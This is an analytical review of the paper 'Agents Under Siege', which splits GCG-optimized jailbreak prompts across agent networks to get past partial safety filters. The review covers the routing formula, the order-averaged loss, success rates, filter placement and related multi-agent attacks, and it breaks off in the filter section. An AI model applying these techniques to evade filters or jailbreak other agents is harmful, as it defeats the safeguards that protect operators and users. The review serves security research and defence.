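# "Agents Under Siege" (2025): optimized jailbreaks in networks of language-model agents

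## The network, the attacker and the question

*Agents Under Siege* (2025) is a paper about attacks on groups of language models that work together by exchanging messages. Rana Muhammad Shahroz Khan (Rana Shahroz in the conference proceedings), Zhen Tan, Sukwon Yun, Charles Fleming and Tianlong Chen posted it as a preprint on 31 March 2025. They presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna and revised the preprint in October. Their main claim is that an attacker can cut a harmful prompt into pieces, send them through a network whose links carry little text and are partly filtered, and still make one model there produce content it should refuse. They report up to sevenfold improvements over conventional attacks and conclude that existing safety filters fail to stop the method.

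### Agents, jailbreaks and filters

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model working inside a larger system. It receives messages, keeps them in a memory and produces output that other parts of the system use. Many agents also use tools. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model reasons about its situation, calls a tool such as an email client, reads the result and begins again. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages to do a task together. Such systems are now common. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) notes that the coding products Claude Code and Codex both let a lead model hand parts of a job to sub-agents.

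Everything an agent receives ends up in a single sequence of tokens. Markers in the text separate the system's instructions, the user's request and tool results, but Hofer and colleagues stress that nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. The model therefore processes a stranger's text through the same mechanisms as text from the agent's owner.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Usually the user writes it and enters it directly. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page that someone else's agent reads. The attack in *Agents Under Siege* has the same aim as a jailbreak, but its delivery resembles prompt injection because the harmful text reaches the target model through other agents.

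A filter is a separate model that classifies messages as safe or harmful. The paper uses versions of Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. A filter on the link between two agents checks only what crosses that link, so it has less text to base its classification on when a prompt arrives in pieces.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The paper's adversarial text comes out of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023. Its inventors present it, in Gray Swan's *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, as the first automated attack designed to get around the safeguards of such models, including closed ones like ChatGPT. The attacker picks the opening words of a compliant answer, *y*, and measures how unlikely the model finds them after an input *x*:

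L(x) = −log p(y | x)

The lower this loss, the more readily the model starts to comply, and the method relies on the model continuing once it has started. The model's gradients (the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input tokens) indicate which token swaps are likely to lower the loss. GCG tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The result usually looks like a readable request with gibberish attached. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so researchers call this a white-box attack.

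GCG still works well on small open models, though unevenly. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran standard GCG directly on five models of about 7 billion parameters and measured success rates from 11% on a DeepSeek model to 94% on Mistral. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defenses, direct attacks succeeded 77% of the time on Mistral and 5% on Llama-3-8B, a gap the paper attributes to Llama's safety training. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-4o judging whether the answers were harmful. They attribute the fall to model size, but the three models also come from different companies and went through different safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The rates also depend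 on how success is measured. Under a cruder test, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3%.

An attacker who lacks access to a closed model's weights must build the text on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. Hofer and colleagues took GCG text that had already worked on the small open model Qwen3-4B and tried it on commercial models from 2025. It succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rate was much higher on larger Qwen models, at roughly 22% to 36%. Their goal was to make an agent misuse a tool, which is harder than making it produce forbidden text, so the figures do not translate directly into jailbreak rates. However, using only text that had already worked on one model favored the attacker, and the text still mostly failed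 outside the Qwen family.

Eddoubi and colleagues moved the block of optimized tokens, unchanged, from the end of the prompt to the beginning, or the reverse. Text built using Llama-2 and tried on another open model, Vicuna, succeeded 24% of the time in its original position and 73% when success in either position counted. Placement can evidently matter a great deal, and an attacker on a network cannot choose it if the pieces of the prompt arrive in an unknown order.

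### Earlier attacks that pass between agents

Earlier papers had also studied attacks on multi-agent systems. *Evil Geniuses* (2023), by Yu Tian and colleagues, introduced an automated framework for testing how robust these systems are. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) planted a manipulated image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million, which chatted in random pairs. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were infected and behaving harmfully. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text instead, hiding a prompt in a document, email or web page that instructs each agent to copy it to the next. *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), classes *Agent Smith* and *Prompt Infection* as failures of containment, in which a harmful influence spreads beyond the agent it entered and remains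 effective elsewhere. In both attacks, the image or prompt is passed on whole and spreads as widely as it can. Shahroz and colleagues instead target a single agent and add three obstacles: each link carries a limited number of tokens, the order of arrival is uncertain, and filters guard only some links.

### The threat model

The system in the paper is an undirected graph whose nodes are agents. A link between two agents, called an edge, lets messages pass in both directions. The pattern of links, called the topology, may be a chain, a tree, a complete graph in which every agent can message every other, or something irregular. Each link has a bandwidth, the largest number of tokens it can carry in one exchange. There are practical reasons to limit what agents pass to each other. Lee and Tiwari note that giving an agent only part of the message history saves computation and spares it irrelevant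 material. An agent that receives an input passes it on to its neighbors, and each agent joins everything it has received into one context and uses that to produce its output.

The attacker enters at one agent and wants to jailbreak another, the target agent, but cannot message it directly. The attacker knows part of the topology, something about where the filters are, and what type of model the target runs.

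Suppose the attacker can write to agent A, and the target T has three neighbors, B, C and D, all of which A can reach. Of the three links into T, only the one from B has a filter. None of these links can carry the whole prompt at once, so the attacker cuts it into three chunks. Delays vary between links, so T may join the chunks in any of 3! = 6 orders. With five chunks, there would be 120 possible orders.

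The attacker must decide how much text to send over each link, and what text will work in whatever order the chunks arrive. Shahroz and colleagues treat the routing as a minimum-cost maximum-flow problem, which means sending as much as possible through a network at the lowest total cost. They choose the text using a loss averaged over the arrival orders. They ask whether this routing and text together are enough to make T misbehave.

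### How realistic the assumptions are

The model depends heavily on agents relaying text unchanged. Some systems come close to this. In one of the two designs that Lee and Tiwari tested, agents share their complete message histories. Agents in practical use more often condense and rewrite what they read. Wang and Mannby observed this in Claude Code, where they planted forged documents in a store of files and asked questions about the contents. When the lead model, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, it pointed out the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim in one. When a weaker sub-agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the files and reported back, its report mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of 180 runs, and Opus 5 accepted the claim in 75.

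Optimized gibberish would probably not survive such a summary, because its effect depends on the exact tokens. Prompt Infection offers some support for this. Lee and Tiwari counted cases of "Deformed Infection" among its failures, in which an agent reproduced the malicious prompt incompletely even though the prompt explicitly told it to reproduce the text. But rewriting is not dependable protection, because an attack that works through its plain meaning may survive it quite well. In the Claude Code experiment, the sub-agent's summary often dropped the clue that would have exposed the forgery but kept the false claim.

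The rule that an agent just joins the chunks it receives is also a simplification. A working agent's context also contains its own instructions, labels that identify the sender, and unrelated messages that may fall between the chunks, but the paper's published algorithm computes the loss on the joined chunks alone. Labels can change the outcome. When Wang and Mannby gave models an identical forged report in two ways, the models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials as the result of a sub-agent's work, and in 18 of 39 as a message from a peer. A smaller technical difficulty, which Hofer and colleagues observe, is that a string optimized in isolation can break into different tokens inside a longer text. Cutting and rejoining a prompt creates several places where this could happen.

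The assumption that the attacker has partial knowledge of the topology is easier to justify. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker can infer how a system's agents are connected, and *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) lists *Agents Under Siege* among the attacks that can benefit from such knowledge and proposes a decoy structure as a defense. But this knowledge may soon be out of date. Yang and colleagues point out that deployed systems can create new agents, reroute messages and change permissions during a run, while many published evaluations hold all of this fixed.

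Shahroz and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the parameters of the system's models, but GCG needs parameters to compute gradients. Both can hold only if the target runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker who knows the model type can then optimize the text on a private copy, though the copy is only an approximation if the operator has fine-tuned the target. Hofer and colleagues found that random token swaps worked about as well as gradient-guided ones in their setting, but they still scored the candidates on a model they could run themselves, so random swaps do not remove the need for a copy. For a closed target, the attacker must use a stand-in model, and the low transfer rates to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply. The transfer tests in "Agents Under Siege" involve three open models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so they cannot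 show what would happen with a closed one.

Shahroz and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They attacked only small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and say later work should include proprietary systems with more advanced safety training, such as GPT-4 and Claude. Their attacker needs some knowledge of the communication structure and the filters, and they do not cover networks whose topology is unknown or changes as the system runs. Their filters and bandwidth limits are static, whereas a real operator might change policies, update defenses or see delays vary. Their agents exchange only text, and they ran every experiment in a controlled environment rather than on a deployed system. They do not mention the assumption that agents relay messages without rewriting them, though working systems may violate it more often than any other simplification in the model.

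## How the attack routes a prompt and makes its order irrelevant

Shahroz and colleagues divide the attack into two consecutive calculations. The first, routing, sets how many tokens to send over each link, which fixes the number and lengths of the chunks that reach the target. This calculation doesn't depend on the text's content. The second, text optimization, fills those chunks with adversarial tokens. Its loss has no term for the filters, although the paper calls it an "evasion" loss, so the attack deliberately evades them only through the routing and the resulting chunk lengths.

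### Routing as a flow problem

Minimum-cost maximum flow is a standard problem in logistics, where the goods might be water in pipes or freight on railways. Here they are tokens. For a link from agent u to agent v, let f(u,v) be the number of adversarial tokens the attacker sends over it, F(u,v) the bandwidth, and G(u,v) the detection risk, which is zero if the link has no filter. The attacker minimizes the total risk over all links:

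Σ G(u,v) · f(u,v)

Two constraints apply:

0 ≤ f(u,v) ≤ F(u,v) for every link

Σ f(w,u) = Σ f(u,w) for every agent u except the entry agent and the target, summing over all agents w

The inequality is the bandwidth limit. The equation, called flow conservation, means that each agent along the way sends on exactly as many tokens as it receives. A further condition sets the total flow from the entry agent to the target at the maximum the network can carry.

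The formula puts sending as many tokens as possible ahead of avoiding detection, although Shahroz and colleagues describe their aim as a balance between the two. They solve it with *max_flow_min_cost*, a function in the free software library NetworkX, which is documented as finding a maximum flow and minimizing the cost only among flows of that size. A longer prompt gives the text optimization more tokens to work with, but the extra tokens may have to cross a filter that a shorter prompt could have avoided.

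### Where a filter helps

A small invented network, not taken from the paper, shows what the formula implies for an operator placing filters. The attacker writes to agent S, which can send 30 tokens to agent A. Two routes lead from A to the target T. The direct link can carry 30 tokens and has a filter with a risk of 0.4 per token. The other route goes through agent B, and each of its links can carry 20 tokens and has no filter.

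The link from S to A limits the flow to 30 tokens. Sending all 30 directly from A to T would cost 30 × 0.4 = 12. The lowest-cost way to send all 30 routes 20 through B at zero cost and the other 10 directly, for a total cost of 10 × 0.4 = 4. Two thirds of the prompt bypasses the filter, and T receives two chunks, of 20 and 10 tokens.

If the operator adds an identical filter to the link from B to T, every token has to cross a filter, and the cost rises to 12. Replacing both filters with a single one on the link from S to A would also give a cost of 12. The table gives the lowest possible cost for each placement, and the cost to an attacker who needs only 20 tokens.

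| Links with a filter | Cost of the full 30 tokens | Cost of a 20-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A–T | 4 | 0 |
| B–T | 0 | 0 |
| A–T and B–T | 12 | 8 |
| S–A | 12 | 8 |

Filters must therefore cover a set of links that includes at least one from every route between the attacker and the target. Graph theorists call such a set a cut, because removing its links would disconnect the two ends. If all the routes share a link, one filter there is enough. In this network, a filter on B–T alone would not stop the prompt, because the direct link can carry all of it.

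Bandwidth limits are a poor substitute for a filter. An attacker could send 20 tokens through B in one exchange and 10 in the next without penalty, and T would keep both sets in memory. The flow formula doesn't account for this because it doesn't include time.

Many networks have no single link shared by every route to the target. In a complete graph of six agents, the target has five neighbors and the attacker may be any of them, so blocking every route takes at least five filters. The operator usually doesn't know where an attacker will enter, which is a reason to concentrate filters around the agents most worth protecting.

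An operator who cannot check a full cut has to choose which links to check. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks links by their position in the network, for example whether an alternative route exists, and by how much the system's accuracy falls when a link is removed or its messages are blanked out. In a simulated customer-service system, checking the top 20% of links prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random 20% and 34.0% for every link. These attacks replaced honest messages with false ones and did not involve split jailbreaks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well such checks would stop the attack of Shahroz and colleagues.

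The same experiments are more informative about attackers who know where the filters are, as the routing calculation assumes. In three sparse networks, Li and colleagues protected two links and let the attacker corrupt three. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew only the ranking of the links, and 58.3% of the time when the attacker also knew which two were protected. Choosing the two at random from the four highest-ranked links before each run lowered the second rate to 47.8%. Randomizing the placement of an incomplete set of filters seems to help somewhat, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded.

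### Problems with the cost formula

The cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so ten tokens in one chunk cost as much as ten chunks of one token each, although a filter could hardly recognize anything harmful in a single token. Shahroz and colleagues measured risk by chunk length, so their formula does not match their own measurements. In the worked example, the formula assigns the same cost of 12 to the filter on S–A and to the pair on A–T and B–T. But if the prompt crosses S–A in one message, the filter there can read all 30 tokens together, while the other two read 20 and 10. If longer chunks are easier to detect, the shared link is an even better place for a filter than the formula suggests.

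The total is also not the probability that a filter catches the attack, since a total of 4 cannot be a probability. *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (Towle and Luedtke, 2017) gives the correct calculation for a related problem, in which a defender places sensors on a network to catch a smuggler who will take the safest path. It assumes that detection on one link is independent of detection on the others, so the chance of getting through undetected is the product of the chances on each link. If a chunk crosses two filters that each independently catch it 40% of the time, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, whereas adding the risks gives 0.8.

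As Towle and Luedtke note, a logarithm turns the product into a sum. An attacker sending a single chunk along a single path could therefore give each filter a weight of −log(1 − p), where p is its chance of catching the chunk, and add the weights. For small p, the weight is nearly equal to p, so adding the raw risks instead makes little difference, but at p = 0.4 the correct weight is 0.51. Independence is also doubtful, because two copies of the same filter checking the same chunk would usually produce the same result, so the second would add almost no chance of detection. The formula is useful for comparing routes, but it does not estimate how often the attack would escape notice.

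A more basic problem is that flow conservation fits poorly with the paper's own description of the agents. In the threat model, an agent passes every input to all its neighbors. Agent A would then send T everything it received from S, and the filter on the direct link would check all 30 tokens. A would also send B as much as that link could carry, so T would receive part of the prompt twice. To reach the cost of 4, A has to send one chunk to B and a different one to T, but the attacker does not control A. The routing calculation therefore gives the attacker more control than such a system would normally allow.

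### Averaging over the arrival orders

The two chunks in the example may reach T in either order, and the order can change the probability of the response because a language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones and their positions. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) gives this explanation and tests it on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with eight random orders of the same material. Performance varied with the order for a large share of the test items.

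Larger and newer models have the problem too. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models collections of items with different labels and controlled where each label appeared. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangements, and the difference was around 90 points for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. The arrangements followed deliberate patterns, so random shuffling would probably do less damage. But the items stayed whole, whereas a bandwidth limit may cut a prompt mid-sentence.

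Shahroz and colleagues deal with this by including every order in the loss. Suppose there are K chunks, C₁ to C_K. Let π be one possible order, x_π the text that results from joining the chunks in that order, and y the compliant response the attacker wants. The Permutation-Invariant Evasion Loss (PIEL) is

PIEL = (1/K!) Σ −log p(y | x_π)

with the sum running over all K! orders. Each term is the ordinary GCG loss for one order, and PIEL is their mean. The token search is GCG with this mean in place of the single loss.

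A prompt with a low mean loss can still fail in some orders. Three chunks, for example, have six possible orders. If the loss is 1.0 for all six, the model gives the wanted response a probability of about 37% in each. If the loss is 0.2 for five orders and 5.0 for the sixth, the mean is still 1.0, but the probability is about 82% in five orders and under 1% in the other. Both prompts have the same PIEL. An attacker who wanted a guarantee for every order would have to minimize the largest loss instead of the mean.

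The mean loss limits the worst case because no order's loss can be negative, so a single order's loss can be at most K! times the mean. This limit becomes weaker as the number of chunks, K, grows. With three chunks and a mean of 0.05, the worst order has a loss of at most 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of at least 74%. With five chunks and the same mean, the loss could be as high as 6 and the probability as low as 0.25%.

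PIEL also gives every order the same weight, although some are more likely than others. In the example, one chunk crosses one link after leaving A and the other crosses two, so the chunk with the shorter path would usually arrive first. Half of the weight in the loss then goes to an order that may rarely occur.

The name "permutation-invariant" describes the loss more accurately than it describes the prompt. *Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) uses the same average to build neural networks that ignore the order of their inputs. The networks apply an order-dependent function to every ordering of the inputs and average the results, so the original order doesn't affect the average. They calculate this average each time they make a prediction, whereas the target agent reads the chunks only once, in the order they arrive. The attacker therefore has no guarantee that the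 order will make little difference to the agent's response.

Murphy and colleagues also describe a simpler way to remove the effect of order, which is to sort the inputs by a fixed rule before processing them. If an agent sorted its messages, for instance by sender, an attacker who knew the rule would have an easier task, because the text would only need to work in one order.

### Sampling the orders

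The full average soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of orders rises from 6 for three chunks to 120 for five. The attacker must run the model separately for each order, and repeat all of these runs for every candidate swap the search considers. Shahroz and colleagues tie the number of chunks to the target's number of neighbors, so densely connected networks require the most computation.

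"Agents Under Siege" solves this with S-PIEL, which averages the loss over a random sample of the orders. If every order is equally likely to be sampled, the sample mean equals, on average, the mean over all orders. Murphy and colleagues use the same shortcut and point out that the estimate varies less as the sample grows, and that sampling every order gives the exact mean.

A random sample of 10 orders out of 120 has a 1 in 12 chance of including any particular order, so sampling makes it easier to overlook a bad one. Drawing a new sample at each step would reduce the problem, since an order missing from one sample may appear in a later one. Murphy and colleagues analyze this kind of repeated sampling for networks whose parameters change gradually during training. GCG instead makes discrete swaps and compares their losses, so with a small sample it may accept a swap that lowers the loss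 for the sampled orders but raises it for the others. In a separate experiment, Shahroz and colleagues examined how large the sample must be in practice.

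## How often the attack succeeded, and what the numbers establish

Shahroz and colleagues tested their attack on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four are the standard releases of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The fifth is a distilled model, Llama-3.1-8B trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The researchers connected the agents in random topologies and ran each test three times. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack counted as successful.

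The requests came from three collections. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, and AdvBench, which the paper calls AdversarialBench, has 520. The third has 1,405 "in-the-wild" prompts, which internet users had already written as jailbreaks. The table gives the average ASR for ordinary GCG text and for the new attack.

| Model | JailbreakBench, GCG | JailbreakBench, new attack | AdvBench, GCG | AdvBench, new attack | In the wild, GCG | In the wild, new attack |
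|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 72.6% | 16.0% | 53.3% | 20.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 46.2% | 6.7% | 40.2% | 14.7% | 41.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.4% | 81.2% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 20.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.0% | 72.0% | 15.5% | 50.6% | 19.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 36.8% | 9.7% | 37.6% |

Without optimized text, the JailbreakBench and AdvBench requests never succeeded. The in-the-wild prompts are already jailbreaks, so they succeeded between 7% and 22% of the time, depending on the model. GCG raised these rates only a little, and on Mistral it slightly lowered the rate.

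The new attack's lead over GCG is too large to be due to chance. With every combination of model and prompt collection, its worst run beat GCG's best run by at least 23 percentage points. The lead is smaller on the two larger collections. Averaged over the five models, the new attack scored 63% against GCG's 9% on JailbreakBench, 47% against 12% on AdvBench, and 51% against 17% on the in-the-wild prompts.

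### Discrepancies between the text and the tables

Some of the paper's headline claims do not match these results. In the introduction, Shahroz and colleagues report success rates of up to 94%, compared with 11% for naive prompting. The 94% figure does not appear in any table, and the highest rate in any single run is 84%, for Mistral on JailbreakBench. The 11% figure does not appear in the main results either. The average success rates there for unmodified prompts are either zero or between 6.9% and 21.5%.

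The claimed improvement of "up to 7×" is unclear because the baseline changes. The abstract uses "conventional attacks", while the introduction uses a vanilla, or unmodified, prompt. Against unmodified prompts, the largest ratio that can be calculated from the averages is 5.4, excluding cases where those prompts had a success rate of zero. Against GCG, the largest ratio is 43, for Llama-2 on JailbreakBench, and the closest to seven is 7.2, for Gemma on the same collection. Such ratios are not very informative when GCG succeeded on only one or two prompts out of 100, so the difference in percentage points is a better guide.

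In its discussion of results, "Agents Under Siege" reports an attack success rate of 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the table lists 46.2% for that model. The 41.3% figure is the distilled model's score.

Some of the reported rates also suggest small departures from the stated design. For AdvBench, the lowest and highest rates come from single runs, so each should be a whole number of prompts divided by the total. All 18 nonzero values are multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 prompts, and several, such as 38.0%, are impossible with 520. On JailbreakBench, three runs of 100 prompts cannot average 46.2%, because the nearest possible values are 46.0% and 46.3%. These discrepancies don't change the main pattern, but anyone citing the paper should take figures from its tables and treat the last digit with caution.

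### What the comparison with GCG measures

For the GCG baseline, Shahroz and colleagues optimized the text as one continuous prompt and then split it into chunks to send through the network, so the search never tested the text in any other order. Suppose such a text works only in its original order and is sent as five chunks. If all 120 orders are equally likely, the chunks will arrive in the original order less than 1% of the time. Shuffling alone could therefore account for much of GCG's low success rate, even if the text works well when entered directly.

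The comparison is still fair for an attacker who has to use this network, and it shows that text optimized for many orders does much better there than text optimized for one. But it doesn't show that the network makes the target easier to jailbreak, though a reader might conclude this from the paper's claim to have found new vulnerabilities in communication between agents. Showing that would require attacking the same model directly, which Shahroz and colleagues didn't do.

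The omission is common. Yang and colleagues' review distinguishes between effects that a multi-agent system inherits from its models and effects that interaction between agents amplifies. If an attack also makes sense against a single agent, a matched test on one agent can separate the two. Of the 21 evaluations they identified where this applied, only six included the test. The other 15 show that an attack works under the tested conditions, but not whether it would have worked as well or better on one agent.

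The direct GCG attacks by Eddoubi and colleagues are a rough substitute for the missing test, since they used 100 AdvBench requests and included two of the same model families. They succeeded 40% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 94% on Mistral-7B. The networked attack's success rates on AdvBench were 53.3% for Llama-2 and 54.3% for Mistral. The network seems to have protected Mistral considerably, but the networked attack did somewhat better than the direct one on Llama-2. The two teams may have used different search budgets, model versions and tests of success, so the Llama-2 difference in particular could easily be an artifact.

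The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to explain. In *AnchorRep*, direct GCG attacks on its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, succeeded only 5% of the time, yet the networked attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 40% to 46% of the time under tighter restrictions. Optimizing the text to work in many orders might make it more robust even when it isn't shuffled. A longer search or a more lenient test of success could also explain the difference.

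Three measurements on the same model would help settle this: intact GCG text entered directly, order-averaged text entered directly, and order-averaged text sent through the network. The difference between the first two would give the effect of the new loss, and the difference between the last two would give the effect of the network. Testing the routing and the loss separately would also help, because the main table has results only for the complete attack. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests a two-part attack this way, with neither part present, each part alone, and both together.

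### How success was judged

Shahroz and colleagues do not say how they decided whether a response was harmful. The choice of method could change the results considerably. For Llama-3.2-1B, Tan and colleagues' refusal-phrase test gave a success rate of 68.7%, compared with 39.9% when GPT-4o was the judge.

GCG is especially prone to this problem because it optimizes for the opening words of the response. A model may begin with "Sure, here is" and continue with something useless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues suggest that attack text that isn't natural language may confuse the target into producing such answers more often, and that common automated judges then mistake them for successes. Comparing two attacks with the same judge is still unfair if the judge makes more mistakes on one of them.

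They give a simple formula for the effect. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. The expected measured rate is

ASR = t · a + f · (1 − a)

If a judge flagged 95% of harmful responses but also 30% of harmless ones, a true success rate of 25% would be measured as about 46%, the rate Shahroz and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench. These error rates are invented, and nothing suggests that the study's were so high. Unmodified requests had a measured success rate of zero, so the study's method did not count ordinary refusals as successes, but it may still have misjudged confused or half-compliant answers, which optimized text is more likely to produce.

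The success rate also depends on how many attempts a method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a rival method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The rival had 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while GCG had one. Even if each attempt has only an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 will work about 98% of the time. In their own test on Llama-2-7B, repeating plain harmful requests 50 times, with no optimized text and the model's randomness turned up, produced an ASR of 83%.

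These differences make it risky to compare the 72.6% for Llama-2 with a figure from another paper. Yang and colleagues make the same point about multi-agent research. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 13 calculated an ASR, but they counted different events. Yang and colleagues recommend stating whether the rate is per agent, per message or per run, and measuring separately how far an attack got. A single end-to-end rate does not distinguish an attack that a filter stopped at the entrance from one that reached several agents before something blocked it.

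An independent replication could resolve much of this uncertainty, but no other group appears to have published one as of December 2026. So far, the evidence is stronger for the gap between the two methods than for any individual percentage.

### Sampling and transfer

To find out how many arrival orders S-PIEL needs to sample, Shahroz and colleagues tested it with five chunks, which can arrive in 120 orders. The attack succeeded 56% of the time with 64 sampled orders, but 8% of the time with 16, about the same rate as ordinary GCG in the main experiment. Because 64 is more than half of the 120 possible orders, sampling that many saves limited computation.

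The two success rates are close to the share of orders in each sample, which is 53% for 64 orders and 13% for 16. This is roughly what one would expect if the text worked in the orders used in the search and failed in nearly all the others. The search would then have produced text fitted to particular orders rather than text that works in any order. Two results are only weak evidence for this explanation, which also requires that the search kept the same sample throughout. If it drew a new sample at every step, the 8% success rate more likely reflects noisy estimates of the loss. Reporting success separately for sampled and unsampled orders would distinguish between these explanations.

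The transfer results look stronger. Text optimized on one model succeeded against another between 61% and 71% of the time on JailbreakBench. So an attacker who is wrong about the target's model family would lose relatively little, at least among these small open models.

Such even results are unusual for GCG. In the direct attacks by Eddoubi and colleagues, transfer depended heavily on direction. Text built on Llama-2 worked on Mistral 44% of the time in its original position, while text built on Mistral never worked on Llama-2. Optimizing for many orders may produce text that depends less on the quirks of one model. But a lenient test of success would also raise the transfer rates, so this explanation needs confirmation with a known judge.

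### Does the topology matter?

Shahroz and colleagues also compared topologies. The attack succeeded about 78% of the time in complete graphs and 60% in chains.

The attack succeeded 60% of the time on chains, which suggests that most of its strength comes from the text. A chain has only one route between the attacker and the target, so the attack cannot choose a route or avoid any filter along the way. Chunks sent along a single route are also less likely to change order. The success rate was 18 percentage points higher on complete graphs. This could be because a complete graph offers routes around the filters, or because it has more links into the target and can deliver a longer prompt.

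Other attacks produce the opposite ranking. In Li and colleagues' simulated customer-service system, attacks succeeded about 35% of the time in chains and 10% in meshes, which are densely connected networks. More links help the defense there because agents can compare the attacker's false messages with honest ones. With a split jailbreak, more links mostly help the attacker, who only needs to get text to one agent. The task also mattered, and when the agents debated a shared question, attacks succeeded only 7% of the time on average.

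The attacker's position can matter more than the number of links. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, placed an attacker in networks of six agents and measured how often it succeeded after ten rounds. In a star, where one central agent connects all the others, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the center and 24% from an outer agent. In a complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other, the rate was 33%, so a star can be safer or more dangerous depending on which agent the attacker controls.

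### Architecture and plain harmful requests

The most extensive comparison of designs is *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026). They study a different threat, in which a malicious user asks a system of tool-using agents, in ordinary language, to do something harmful. The user doesn't optimize gibberish, split a prompt to fit narrow links or try to get past a filter. The researchers ran three existing single-agent tests, covering web browsing, writing code and operating a desktop computer, on 13 arrangements of agents. They kept the tasks the same and varied the agents' roles, their topology and what they could see of each other's work.

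They include a single-agent comparison, which "Agents Under Siege" lacks. The table shows how often GPT-4o, their main model, completed the harmful task when it worked alone and when four specialized agents shared the work. In the star, a central agent instructs the specialists, while in the mesh they communicate directly with each other.

| Environment | Harmful tasks | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
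|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 100 | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code | 160 | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 44 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

Eight of the nine multi-agent results are worse than the single agent's, but the ranking of the topologies changes with the environment. The star was the most dangerous topology for browsing and the least dangerous of the three for the other tasks. Hagag and colleagues conclude that no single design is universally safer. The desktop figures deserve less weight because they rest on few tasks: 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

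They think the differences depend on how much of the harmful goal each agent can see. In the browsing star, the central agent breaks the request into individual actions, such as clicking a button, which a specialist has little reason to refuse. In the mesh, each agent sees the whole goal and can refuse it. In the coding chain, the request passes through design, coding, review and testing, and may look like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents. In the attack of Shahroz and colleagues, however, the pieces of the prompt are reassembled in the target's context, so the target processes the whole prompt before it complies. Evidence that dividing up a task weakens refusals is therefore weak evidence that dividing up a prompt does.

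Hagag and colleagues also checked their automated judges by hand. They corrected 15 scoring errors, then found and corrected discrepancies in 7% of a further sample of logs. Even with named judges and published scoring rules, differences of a few points in such experiments may not mean much.

The choice of model often mattered more than the architecture. When Hagag and colleagues divided the browsing tasks between two specialists, the rate of completed harmful tasks rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding tasks. Rates that low leave little room for differences between topologies. The 18-point gap between complete graphs and chains in "Agents Under Siege" was measured on small open models, and it could disappear in a system whose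 models refuse more reliably.

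## How the filters performed, and which defenses address the gap

Shahroz and colleagues tested five filters from Meta: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, the 8-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, and the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. For each prompt, they generated a random network in which no agent had more than three links, ran the routing calculation and cut the prompt into chunks of the resulting lengths. They did this with plain requests, GCG text and the text of the new attack.

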